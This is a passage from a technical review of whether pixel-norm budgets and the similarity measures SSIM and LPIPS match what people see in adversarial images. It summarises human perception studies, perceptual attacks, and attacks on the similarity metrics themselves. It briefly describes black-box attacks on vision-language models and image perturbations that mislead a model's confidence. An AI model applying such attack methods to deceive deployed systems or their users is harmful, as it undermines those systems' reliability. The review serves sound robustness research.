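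### The best approximation

Sen and colleagues also rejected three alternatives to norms, none of which gave a constant value for just noticeable changes. These were SSIM, the distance between two images in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, and earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement that would turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. On the macaw, for example, the median distance in the network's features was 1.8 for 288 scattered red values and 13.6 for PGD. The higher value for PGD is unsurprising, since PGD searches for changes that affect the network strongly.

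A measure that is wrong in principle can still be a useful approximation. To compare the measures as approximations, the researchers calculated how much each one varied across all the just noticeable versions of an image. They first divided each measure by the distance it gave between the original and a black image, to put all the measures on a similar scale. The l_3 norm varied least of those tested, though it still varied considerably.

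The medians for the panda suggest why an intermediate norm did best and why none did well. Suppose people notice s_1 changed values at strength a_1, and s_2 changed values at strength a_2. The two perturbations have the same l_p size if

p = log(s_2/s_1) / log(a_1/a_2)

The strengths are 31 for the 96 coloured pixels and 6 for the central square, which gives p ≈ 2.8. The strength for the whole picture is 9.5, and comparing it with the coloured pixels gives p ≈ 5.8. For the square and the whole picture, the formula gives a negative number, so the two are not equal in any norm.

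The l_3 result depends on the choice of perturbations, most of which no attacker would use, and perhaps on how the researchers scaled the measures. It also leaves out the trials in which people gave up. Because it comes from only three photographs, it is weak evidence for replacing l_2 or l_∞ with l_3. The case against an exact threshold is stronger, because one image that breaks a universal rule is enough to disprove it. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that their participants had seen the original image, which a person inspecting images in practice may not have.

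A norm may rank images better when they all come from the same kind of search. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar showed 20 people an original image and up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. They used ten originals, all traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs. Each person's selection differed from the group's average selection by 0.73 choices on average, while the five versions with the smallest l_1 distances differed from it by 1.18.

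Salamati and colleagues concluded correctly that people agree with one another and differ from the l_1 ranking, but the ranking was fairly close to people's choices. Five images picked at random from the 20 would differ from the group's average by 3.75 choices. The l_1 norm therefore matched the group's average much better than chance, and somewhat worse than a typical participant did.

### Finding altered images without the original

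In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how noticeable four attacks are at the same budget, ε = 16. The attacks target models that answer questions about images. Ten people each looked at 40 images, ten from each attack, without seeing the originals.

All 40 images were altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% of those from SSA-CWA, 32% of those from M-Attack-V2 and 30% of those from M-Attack.

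These percentages show that some attacks are much more conspicuous than others at the same ε. They don't measure how often people detected the changes. Everyone had to pick half the images, so the four figures would average 50% whether every change was obvious or none was visible. The perturbations may also have differed in l_1 or l_2 norm, so the comparison is evidence against using ε as a measure of visibility, but not against every norm.

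Estimating detection also requires knowing how often people call an unaltered image altered. A second study by Zhao and colleagues measured this for M-Attack-V2 by showing participants 25 altered and 25 clean images in random order and asking them to judge each one separately.

| Budget | Altered images called altered | Clean images called altered |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | 42% | 2% |
| ε = 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% |

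Some of the correct answers at ε = 8 were probably lucky guesses. Let H be the share of altered images that people call altered, and F the share of clean ones. If people truly see the change in a share k of the altered images, and judge the rest as they judge clean ones, then H = k + (1 − k)F. Solving for k gives

k = (H − F)/(1 − F)

This is about 41% at ε = 16 and 22% at ε = 8. Halving ε therefore roughly halved real detection, although the raw figures fell by only a third.

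Even at ε = 16, participants who knew that some images were altered missed more than half of the altered ones. The median participant in the panda experiment noticed the FGSM perturbation at about a quarter of that ε. The two results are not directly comparable because the images and attacks differ, but being able to compare an image with its original probably explains part of the gap.

### Mistakes after a brief glimpse

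Adversarial images made for one network often fool another. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also fool people. They attacked ten networks at once with an iterative gradient method, after adding a layer to the front of each network that blurs the image away from its centre, as the eye does. They let each pixel value change by up to 32 out of 255, which is enough to be noticeable but, in their judgement, too little to change what the picture shows.

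The 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by rapidly changing patterns of noise, and then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Such a brief view makes people err often enough for a small effect to show up. It is also thought to limit the brain's use of feedback connections, which the networks in the study lack.

Any strong perturbation might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image, which keeps its size and texture but stops its parts from lining up with the object. On two networks that the attack had not used, the upright perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89% of images, depending on the condition, while the inverted ones changed the answers on fewer than 1.5%.

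People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the same data as Experiment 1 in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference in error rate. This is a second report of one experiment, not a replication.

In another condition, neither available answer was correct. A participant choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane that the attack had altered to make the networks classify it as a dog. With a budget of 40, people chose the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was clear in their faster answers but not in their slowest third. This condition shows that the perturbation pulls people towards a particular answer and does not just confuse them, but it cannot show that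 anyone mistook an aeroplane for a dog, because "aeroplane" was not an option.

An adversarial example for people is slightly awkward to define, because people's labels normally decide what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues treated the label of the unaltered image as correct and argued that people with unlimited time would still give that label to the altered image. By that standard, their perturbations caused hurried viewers to make mistakes without changing what the picture showed.

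When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the effect did not disappear completely. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial perturbations and 8.9% with the control. They concede that the perturbations may have covered details that people need to tell cats from dogs, which could also explain some of the original result. Most people still gave the original label, so this is evidence of a modest rise in mistakes at a budget four times the usual 8/255.

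### Small perturbations and forced choices

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether perturbations with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 would influence people who had no time limit. They made the images with the basic iterative method against an ensemble of six networks. At each step, they rotated, resized and shifted the image at random so that the result would depend less on each participant's screen and viewing position.

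Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Each of the three experiments had nearly 400 participants, who each made 96 choices, not counting attention checks. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices across all four budgets that agreed with the networks; random guessing would give 50%.

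| Experiment | The two versions | The question | Agreement with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Altered to look more, or less, like the true class to a network | Which looks more like the true class? | 53–55% |
| 3 | Altered towards another class, or altered by the mirror image of that perturbation | Which looks more like the other class? | 55–57% |
| 4 | Altered towards one of two other classes | Which looks more like the first, or the second, of those classes? | 55–57% |

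The experiments complement one another. In the second, networks and people might agree simply because both are more likely to pick a sharper cat. The third controls for the size and texture of the perturbation, but the mirrored perturbation blends into the photograph differently. In a separate test, people found the adversarial versions more distorted than the mirrored ones, though further analysis suggested that they did not base their choices on this.

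The fourth experiment rules out both explanations. Participants had to pick the version more like one class in some blocks of trials, and the version more like the other class in the rest. Someone who always chose the sharper or less distorted image would give the same answer to both questions and score 50% overall.

Even at ε = 2, participants in the fourth experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network that the attack had not used chose it 85.3% of the time. If people choose at random whenever the perturbation does not sway them, it swayed them in only 4% of trials, since 4% plus half of the remaining 96% is 52%. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. The effect on people is real, but so small that measuring it took tens of thousands of choices.

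This influence also falls far short of changing the label people give an image. Participants had to answer questions like which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat. Neither does, so the pictures' real subject didn't help them choose, and a very faint influence could decide the answer. When participants classified single images directly, they made relatively few mistakes, even at ε = 16. A perturbation can therefore have some effect on people's judgement without changing the label, so a norm bound that guarantees the label stays the same does not guarantee that people respond to the altered image exactly as they would to the original.

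In an earlier dispute, how well people predicted a machine's labels depended heavily on the answers they could choose from. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported that people can anticipate how a machine will label adversarial images, including television-like static and collages of features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly across people and images. They attributed the remaining agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which work when there are few answers to choose from. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

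That objection applies less to the experiments with paired photographs, which show the same scene with only slight differences. But these experiments measure a relative preference, not what people think they see. Veerabadran and colleagues and Elsayed and colleagues both raise the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. Neither group tested this, and a two-point shift in which omelette people say looks more like a cat is weak evidence for it.

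The kind of network used for the attack mattered more than those small shifts might suggest. At ε = 16, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people whether an image made with convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the picture, or one made with vision transformers, which can combine information from any part of it, looked closer to the target class. People chose the transformers' image in about 60% to 63% of trials. Both images had the same budget, so the difference came from the pattern of the perturbations. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges.

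### Perturbations that change what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects with perturbations from adversarially trained networks. They altered photographs of animals and showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Participants then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The original category was always an option, so the answers measure changes in how people labeled the images more directly than a choice between two wrong answers does.

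The largest budget was an l_2 length of 30. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a perturbation of this size would change each value by about 0.077, or 20 levels out of 255. Gaziv and colleagues chose this limit because people's answers remain stable under random perturbations up to that size. Perturbations from an ordinary network also had very little effect on people. But when the perturbations came from a network adversarially trained at an l_2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

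The 90% figure alone does not show that the pictures had come to resemble other animals, because someone who recognised nothing and guessed among the nine categories would miss the original one 89% of the time. A second experiment, in which the attack targeted a chosen category, settles this. People named that category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending the photograph with a real picture of the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. The 90% and 60% figures are both corrected for inattentive answers.

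The attack also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where people named the target 55% of the time. For images that started as pure noise, the figure was 70%, although many of those results looked unconvincing for some categories. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original category, but even 800 milliseconds is too short for careful inspection.

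This experiment shows directly that an l_2 bound of 30 does not preserve labels. Random noise, an ordinary network's perturbation and a robust network's perturbation can all have the same length, but only the last reliably changes what people report. However, a length of 30 is very large by the standards of adversarial training. It is ten times the bound used to train the network, and Tramèr and colleagues needed a length of only 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. The surprise is that a network can find such a change for almost any starting picture and steer people towards a chosen answer.

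People were also less sensitive than the networks. Gaziv and colleagues typically needed perturbations about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second network with the same training. Perturbations from networks adversarially trained with a budget of 1 affected people less, and perturbations from networks trained with a budget of 10 were also less effective for a given length.

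The source of the perturbations therefore explains most of the contrast with the small shifts at ε = 16. An l_∞ budget of 16 allows almost as much change per value as an l_2 length of 30 spread evenly over the image. Yet people made few labelling mistakes under the l_∞ budget, where the attack used ordinary networks, and abandoned the original label in most trials at the l_2 length. The tasks also differed, but Gaziv and colleagues used an ordinary network as a control, which supports the same conclusion within a single experiment.

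All these results are averages over participants, and the threshold hypothesis likewise refers to a median observer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) looks at how people differ from one another. It starts from the premise that people may disagree about what they see in an image near the boundary between two of a network's classes. The researchers generated such images and used a limited number of people's answers to adjust networks to individual differences. If people disagree about what an altered image shows, a single budget can preserve the label for all of them only if it is small enough for the most easily swayed person.

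## Computed similarity measures compared with norms

Image engineers have developed similarity measures that account for things a norm leaves out, such as where the pixels change and what the picture shows there. If one of these measures matched people's judgements closely enough, an attack could use it as its limit instead of a norm. Of these measures, papers on adversarial examples mostly use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Sharif and colleagues used to steer their attacks, and learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS).

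### Computing SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM compares two images, a and b, one small window at a time. Let μ_a and μ_b be the average pixel values in a window and σ_a² and σ_b² the variances. The covariance σ_ab is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The score for the window is

[(2μ_a·μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)] × [(2σ_ab + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)]

The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and structure. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. The SSIM of the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

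In a window whose pixel values have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, raising every value by 20 gives an SSIM score of 0.98, while moving each value up or down by 20 at random gives about 0.68. The two changes have the same size in every l_p norm. The same noise scores about 0.21 in a smooth window with a standard deviation of 5, and about 0.93 in a textured one with a standard deviation of 50. These scores are consistent with Wang and Bovik's demonstrations that noise disturbs a picture more than brightening does, and that texture hides noise. They are not independent confirmation, since Wang and Bovik helped to develop SSIM.

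LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images. The network is usually an image classifier such as AlexNet. At each position in each layer, it produces a vector with one entry per channel, where each channel responds to a particular kind of pattern. LPIPS scales every vector to length 1, subtracts the vectors of one image from those of the other, and adds up the squared differences. In the version that Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) use in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, the distance is

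d(a, b) = √( Σ_l (1/(w_l·h_l)) Σ_p ‖ĝ_{l,p}(a) − ĝ_{l,p}(b)‖₂² )

Here ĝ_{l,p} is the scaled vector at position p in layer l, and w_l and h_l are the layer's width and height. If the vector at one position is (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared difference is 0.08. If the second image's vector is (6, 8) instead, the difference is zero, because only the proportions between channels count.

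The original LPIPS also multiplies each channel by a weight fitted to human judgements. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) write this weighted version without the square root. If all the weights are 1, their distance is the square of the one Laidlaw and colleagues use, so 0.5 on Laidlaw and colleagues' scale is 0.25 on theirs. An LPIPS value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which network and version produced it.

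### Ratings of 360 adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) tested fifteen similarity measures and three norms against human ratings in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They altered twelve ImageNet photographs to attack Inception v3, using FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, the momentum attack, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Each attack had five settings, chosen to range from invisible changes to severe damage, which gave 360 altered images.

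In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The average of these ratings is the image's score. The researchers then compared the scores with each measure in two main ways. Spearman's correlation compares only the order in which people and the measure rank the images. With n images and no ties it is

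ρ = 1 − 6·Σ r_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where r_i is the difference between the i-th image's two ranks. A measure that swaps two neighbours among five images has ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Pearson's correlation measures how well the values themselves agree, after a fitted curve has converted the measure to the rating scale.

| Measure | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
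| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| l_2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| l_0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| l_∞ | 0.517 | 0.645 |

MAD (most apparent distortion), which treats faint and obvious damage differently, ranked first on both criteria. Fezza and colleagues concluded that norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible adversarial perturbations are and that the other measures are a solid alternative.

Their results support this for l_∞ but hardly for l_2. By Spearman's correlation, only MAD ranked the images better than l_2 did. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) tied with it, and the other thirteen measures, SSIM among them, did worse. The tie was inevitable, because PSNR is l_2 on a logarithmic scale:

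PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255²·n / ‖δ‖₂²)

n is the number of pixel values. For images of the same size, PSNR and l_2 always give the same ranking, so PSNR's higher Pearson correlation must come from the shape of its scale.

The poor result for l_∞ may be partly due to the choice of attacks. In this experiment, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack do not limit the largest change to a pixel value, and the strongest setting of the basic iterative method was ε = 3, which is more than the whole pixel range. Once a single pixel value has moved from one end of its range to the other, l_∞ cannot rise, however much the rest of the image changes. l_∞ would probably rank the damage better among images from a single attack whose limit actually restricts the changes.

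Twelve photographs are a small sample, and all six attacks add noise-like patterns, so the ratings are weak evidence about rotations or colour shifts. The wide range of damage also makes high correlations easier to achieve. A measure can separate faint noise from a ruined picture and still fail to predict where people begin to see a difference. SSIM and network features failed to predict that point in Sen and colleagues' experiment.

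LPIPS, which was not among the fifteen measures, is usually tested on a dataset called BAPPS. People see a reference image and two distorted versions of it, and choose the version closer to the reference. A measure's score is the average share of people who agree with its choice. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) gives scores of 63.2% for l_2, 63.1% for SSIM and 69.8% for LPIPS on 36,344 such comparisons. Guessing would score 50%, and no measure could reach 100% because people disagree with one another. On the 12,227 comparisons where everyone agreed, the scores rise to 79.7% for l_2, 80.8% for SSIM and 92.4% for LPIPS.

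These distortions are more varied than those in Fezza and colleagues' images, and include the output of programs that sharpen or colour pictures. LPIPS clearly performs best on them, but it has an advantage because its weights were fitted to other comparisons from the same dataset. SSIM is no better than l_2 on the full set.

### Limiting an attack by LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS to define the set of images an attacker may choose from. The attack searches for an image x' that raises the classifier's loss while d(x, x'), its LPIPS distance from the original image x, stays within a limit ε. Either the classifier under attack or a separate network can supply the features used to compute the distance.

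Their first method, perceptual PGD, follows the same plan as ordinary PGD, but both the step and the projection are harder than with a norm. Let g be the gradient of the loss, and let J be the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. For a small step δ, the LPIPS distance is about ‖Jδ‖₂, so the attack has to maximise g·δ subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η. At the best δ, the vector g points in the same direction as the gradient of ‖Jδ‖₂², which is 2JᵀJδ. Solving for δ and scaling it to use the whole step gives

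δ = η·(JᵀJ)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g)

If J is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary l_2 step. If instead two pixels have equal gradients, g = (1, 1), but changing the first moves the features twice as far as changing the second, the step is about η·(0.22, 0.89), which puts most of the change into the pixel that affects LPIPS less.

For an image with 150,528 values, JᵀJ has about 23 billion entries, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the step without forming the full matrix. They also approximate the projection, because the permitted set has an irregular shape.

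The second method, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

L(x') − λ·max(0, d(x, x') − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds an image within the limit. For adversarial training, the researchers use a faster version that neither searches over λ nor projects at the end, so some training images fall outside the limit.

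### People's judgements of LPIPS distances

Laidlaw and colleagues ran an online study to test whether LPIPS tracks what people see in adversarial images. They used seven attacks, each at three budgets. Two attacks limited LPIPS distance, and two others limited l_2 and l_∞ distance. The remaining three changed JPEG coefficients, moved pixels using Xiao and colleagues' method, and recoloured the image. Participants saw the original and altered images in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second gap, and said whether they were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the images were identical, participants called them different 4.1% of the time.

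The average LPIPS distance for each attack and budget correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. AlexNet gave the best result of the networks tested. Even features from an untrained network correlated better than l_2 did.

This correlation is the best evidence for using LPIPS as a limit, because it covers very different kinds of change. However, it uses averages over many images, which removes the variation between images. An attacker works on single images, and a measure that gets the averages right can still be far off for some of them.

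Laidlaw and colleagues also compared distances across the five other attacks. The l_p distances differed greatly between attacks, but changes that people found about equally noticeable had similar LPIPS distances. A moderate LPIPS limit therefore covers all five kinds of attack, whereas an l_2 or l_∞ ball would have to be very large to contain them, and training on such a large ball works badly.

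### Robustness to attacks absent from training

If one LPIPS limit covers many kinds of change, training against it should protect a model from attacks not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues called this perceptual adversarial training and tested it on CIFAR-10, with an l_∞ bound of 8/255 and an l_2 bound of 1. In the table, "all four" is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under all four attacks listed before it. The third row is for a model trained on whichever of the four attacks gave the highest loss for each image.

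| Training | Unaltered | l_∞ | l_2 | Moved pixels | Recolouring | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l_∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| LPIPS, model's own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
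| LPIPS, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Training against LPIPS matched or beat training against all four attacks together, without using any of them and in a quarter of the time. With AlexNet features, it protected better against attacks that move pixels than training on those attacks did, with 64.5% accuracy compared with 53.9%. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the best perceptually trained model kept 32.5% accuracy when an attacker could choose among five attacks, compared with 12.3% for training against l_2 and 0.5% for training against l_∞.

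The AlexNet version protects against a broader range of attacks than the l_∞-trained model, but its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and about 20 points lower under the l_∞ attack. A defender who expects only small l_∞ changes would do better with ordinary adversarial training. The method also didn't solve the problem it was designed for, since LPA still reduced the best model's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet photographs.

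### Small changes that mislead the measures

SSIM can be high for two images that show different things. Sharif and colleagues give examples with scores of 0.89 and 0.95. This happens partly because SSIM is averaged over windows. If 5% of the windows score 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.95, and changing 5% of a picture can be enough to replace its subject.

LPIPS has a different weakness. It relies on a neural network, so adversarial examples may fool it too. Ghildyal and Liu attacked several measures on the 12,227 comparisons with unanimous answers. They altered the image that everyone had chosen as closer to the reference until the measure rated it further from the reference than the other image. Their version of PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 4 levels out of 255. The next table gives the share of correct choices that the attack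 reversed, and the share of all comparisons that each measure would still get right, calculated from their counts.

| Measure | Correct before attack | Correct choices reversed | Correct after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_2 | 79.7% | 24% | 61% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 38% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 20% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 72% |

LPIPS was the most accurate of the four measures before the attack and the least accurate after it. Changing one pixel reversed 82% of its correct choices. DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also compares network features, but it resisted PGD slightly better than l_2 did, so measures of this kind need not be as fragile as LPIPS. DISTS did worse against single-pixel changes, which reversed 67% of its choices.

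An attacker does not need to know which similarity measure is in use. Ghildyal and Liu selected 2,726 images whose pixels had been moved to fool LPIPS with AlexNet features, altered them further with 20 steps of PGD against the same measure, and tested them on other measures. The altered images reversed 43% of the correct choices made by LPIPS with a different network, 33% of those made by DISTS and 12% of those made by l_2.

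A simple inequality limits what an attacker can do to l_2. If a is the altered image and r is the reference, then

| ‖a + δ − r‖₂ − ‖a − r‖₂ | ≤ ‖δ‖₂

so a small perturbation can change the distance only by a small amount. The attack can reverse a choice only when the two images were already at nearly the same distance. In a second dataset with larger images and clear preferences, PGD reversed only 6% of l_2's correct choices, compared with 73% of LPIPS's. No comparably tight limit holds for an ordinary network's features.

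Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that their perturbations were invisible and did not test this on participants. Ghazanfari and colleagues did not test visibility on participants either, which matters more because their changes are larger. They searched for perturbations that raise LPIPS as much as possible within an l_∞ size of 0.05, or about 13 levels out of 255. Nearly all their ImageNet images ended up with an LPIPS distance above 0.5, which they treat as the point where people see a difference. They call a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, but the median participant in the panda experiment noticed the FGSM perturbation at about 4 levels. LPIPS may have exaggerated these changes, but they may still have been visible.

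### Repairing the measure

Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed training the LPIPS similarity measure on adversarial examples. LPIPS normally gets its weights by learning to predict which of two distorted images people prefer. Their version, R-LPIPS, learns the same task while an attacker perturbs one of the images to raise the prediction error.

R-LPIPS only partly fixes the vulnerability of LPIPS to attack. For distortions produced by neural networks, an l_∞ attack of 8/255 lowered the score of ordinary LPIPS from 83.5% to between 68% and 70%, depending on which image the attacker changed. R-LPIPS scored 83.0% without an attack and about 75% with one. For traditional distortions such as noise, R-LPIPS scored nearly four points lower than LPIPS without an attack and about two points higher under attack.

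Ghazanfari and colleagues then used R-LPIPS as the limit for new attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' models. With a limit of 0.5, the accuracy of the model trained with AlexNet features fell to 4.3% under perceptual PGD and 0.2% under LPA, compared with 26.6% and 9.8% when ordinary LPIPS set the limit. They concluded that the defence is easy to break. But R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS to the same perturbations, so a limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. Without a test of how visible the changes are in each set of images, it is unclear whether accuracy fell further because the attack was better or because the limit was looser.

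*LipSim* (2023) introduces a similarity measure with provable limits on how far a small perturbation can move its scores. It also reports that an l_2 attack of size 1.0 raised the average distance given by DreamSim, a newer measure built on network features, from 0 to about 0.6. LipSim's guarantee covers perturbations inside an l_2 ball, so using the measure in place of a norm still involves relying on one.

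Most of these attacks produce a large measured distance from a small change. If such a measure sets the limit, it excludes images that look like the original. A visible change with a low distance is worse, since the limit then admits an unacceptable image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) gives a mild example, in which JPEG compression had low LPIPS distances even where it left significant artefacts. Some errors of both kinds are to be expected, since a distance measure free of them would already amount to a perfect classifier.

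### Similarity scores in recent papers

Recent papers often keep an l_∞ budget and also report SSIM and LPIPS. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) do this in *RAID*, a collection of adversarial images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. Higher LPIPS and lower SSIM both mean a greater difference from the original image.

| Budget | Average LPIPS | Average SSIM |
|---|---|---|
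| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a lower score means less measured distortion but doesn't establish that people can't see the change. The scores also vary widely between images with the same budget. At 8/255, the standard deviation of LPIPS is 0.07, almost as large as the average.

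In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model for answering questions about pictures gave the same answer with a misleading level of confidence. To put their 8/255 perturbation in context, they also measured two harmless operations.

| Change | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at high quality | 0.006 | 0.967 |
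| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes an image about as much as the crop does; measured by SSIM, it changes the image much less. The perturbation is described as small but sometimes visible on close inspection. The crop is a useful reference for the scale of these scores but a poor guide to what people notice. It moves edges slightly, which lowers SSIM a great deal, though few people would see the change without the original. The attack adds a pattern that can show up on a plain background.

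SSIM and LPIPS can also give conflicting estimates of an attack's strength. In the 2026 paper on reconstruction-based detectors, one version of an attack with ε = 3 had an average LPIPS of about 0.24 and an SSIM of about 0.96. The images in *RAID* with the same average LPIPS have an SSIM of only 0.63. The two papers may have used different versions of LPIPS, but the measures also conflict within the first paper, where another version of the attack raised LPIPS to about 0.38 while SSIM stayed near 0.96.

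This leaves researchers some freedom to prefer the measure that suits them. *Anti-I2V* (2026) presents a perturbation that protects photographs from being turned into fake videos. The perturbation had the lowest SSIM of the six methods compared, 0.80, and a middling LPIPS of 0.200. The paper attributes this to colour changes that people hardly notice but SSIM and PSNR penalise. That is plausible, but the paper supports it with computed scores, not ratings from people.

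Some engineers get better results from older models of human vision. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) uses one that predicts the just noticeable change at each point from local brightness and texture. Changes made with this model reached an average l_∞ size of 14.5 levels but were very hard to see, because they fell mostly on textured areas. An ordinary l_∞ perturbation of only 4 levels was visible in sea and sky. LPIPS captured these effects less well than the older models for changes this small. The visibility claims are the researcher's own impressions, but they fit the finding that visibility depends on where a change falls.

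### Other values of p and combined limits

A less drastic response is to keep norms and choose them better. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tested values of p between 1 and 2 in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*. They assumed that a perturbation is harder to see if it is sparse, with most of the change in a few pixels, and smooth, with little difference between neighbouring pixels. One of their two measures of sparsity is

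(√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1)

which is 0 when all n values change equally and 1 when only one changes. For the four-pixel perturbation (3, 0, −4, 0), it is (2 − 7/5)/1 = 0.6. They measured smoothness partly by blurring the perturbation and checking how much it changed.

To compare norms fairly, Duhme and colleagues chose each budget so that the attack cut the model's accuracy to a third of its normal level. Across nine network designs and four datasets, values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between sparsity and smoothness, though the best value depended on the model and the images. Sparsity and smoothness do not measure what people see. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, which used human judges, the norm that varied least was l_3, which is outside the range that Duhme and colleagues tested.

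Shirian and colleagues combine two norms by capping how much an l_1 attack can change each pixel. A cap of 32/255 only slightly reduced the success of attacks on ordinarily trained models, so the fully black or white pixels that an l_1 budget alone allows were mostly unnecessary. The cap removes this kind of visible change, but a person may still see a change of 32 levels.

### What a norm still offers

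Projection onto an l_∞ ball is exact and takes little computation, and anyone can check the result. Khanmohammadi and colleagues confirmed that all 120,000 of their stored images were within 8/255 of the originals. With LPIPS, both the step and the projection are approximations that require many more passes through a network. An approximate search may also miss adversarial images, which would make a defence look better than it is.

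Norms also make robustness easier to prove. The proof for the certified digit model relies on a limit on how far changes inside an l_∞ ball can move the model's output. The l_∞ ball has the same simple shape around every image. The boundary of an LPIPS ball depends on a second network, so a proof would have to account for both networks.

A third advantage of norms is that results can be compared across papers. A budget of 8/255 allows the same set of images in every paper that uses the same test pictures, regardless of how those images look to people. The set allowed by an LPIPS limit of 0.5 depends on the network, the weights and whether the formula includes the square root. When perceptual training computes LPIPS from the features of the model being trained, the set also changes from one training step to the next.

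## Evidence from how attackers behave

A norm bound is a realistic limit on attackers only if they need to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues examined when that is the case, classifying attackers by whether they must start from a given input and by what the finished input must be like.

| Class | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input | Nobody can tell it from the original | No compelling example found |
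| Content-preserving change | A given input | It still shows the same content | A pirated boxing broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Free choice | It looks like a real input | A banned visitor whose disguise passes both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
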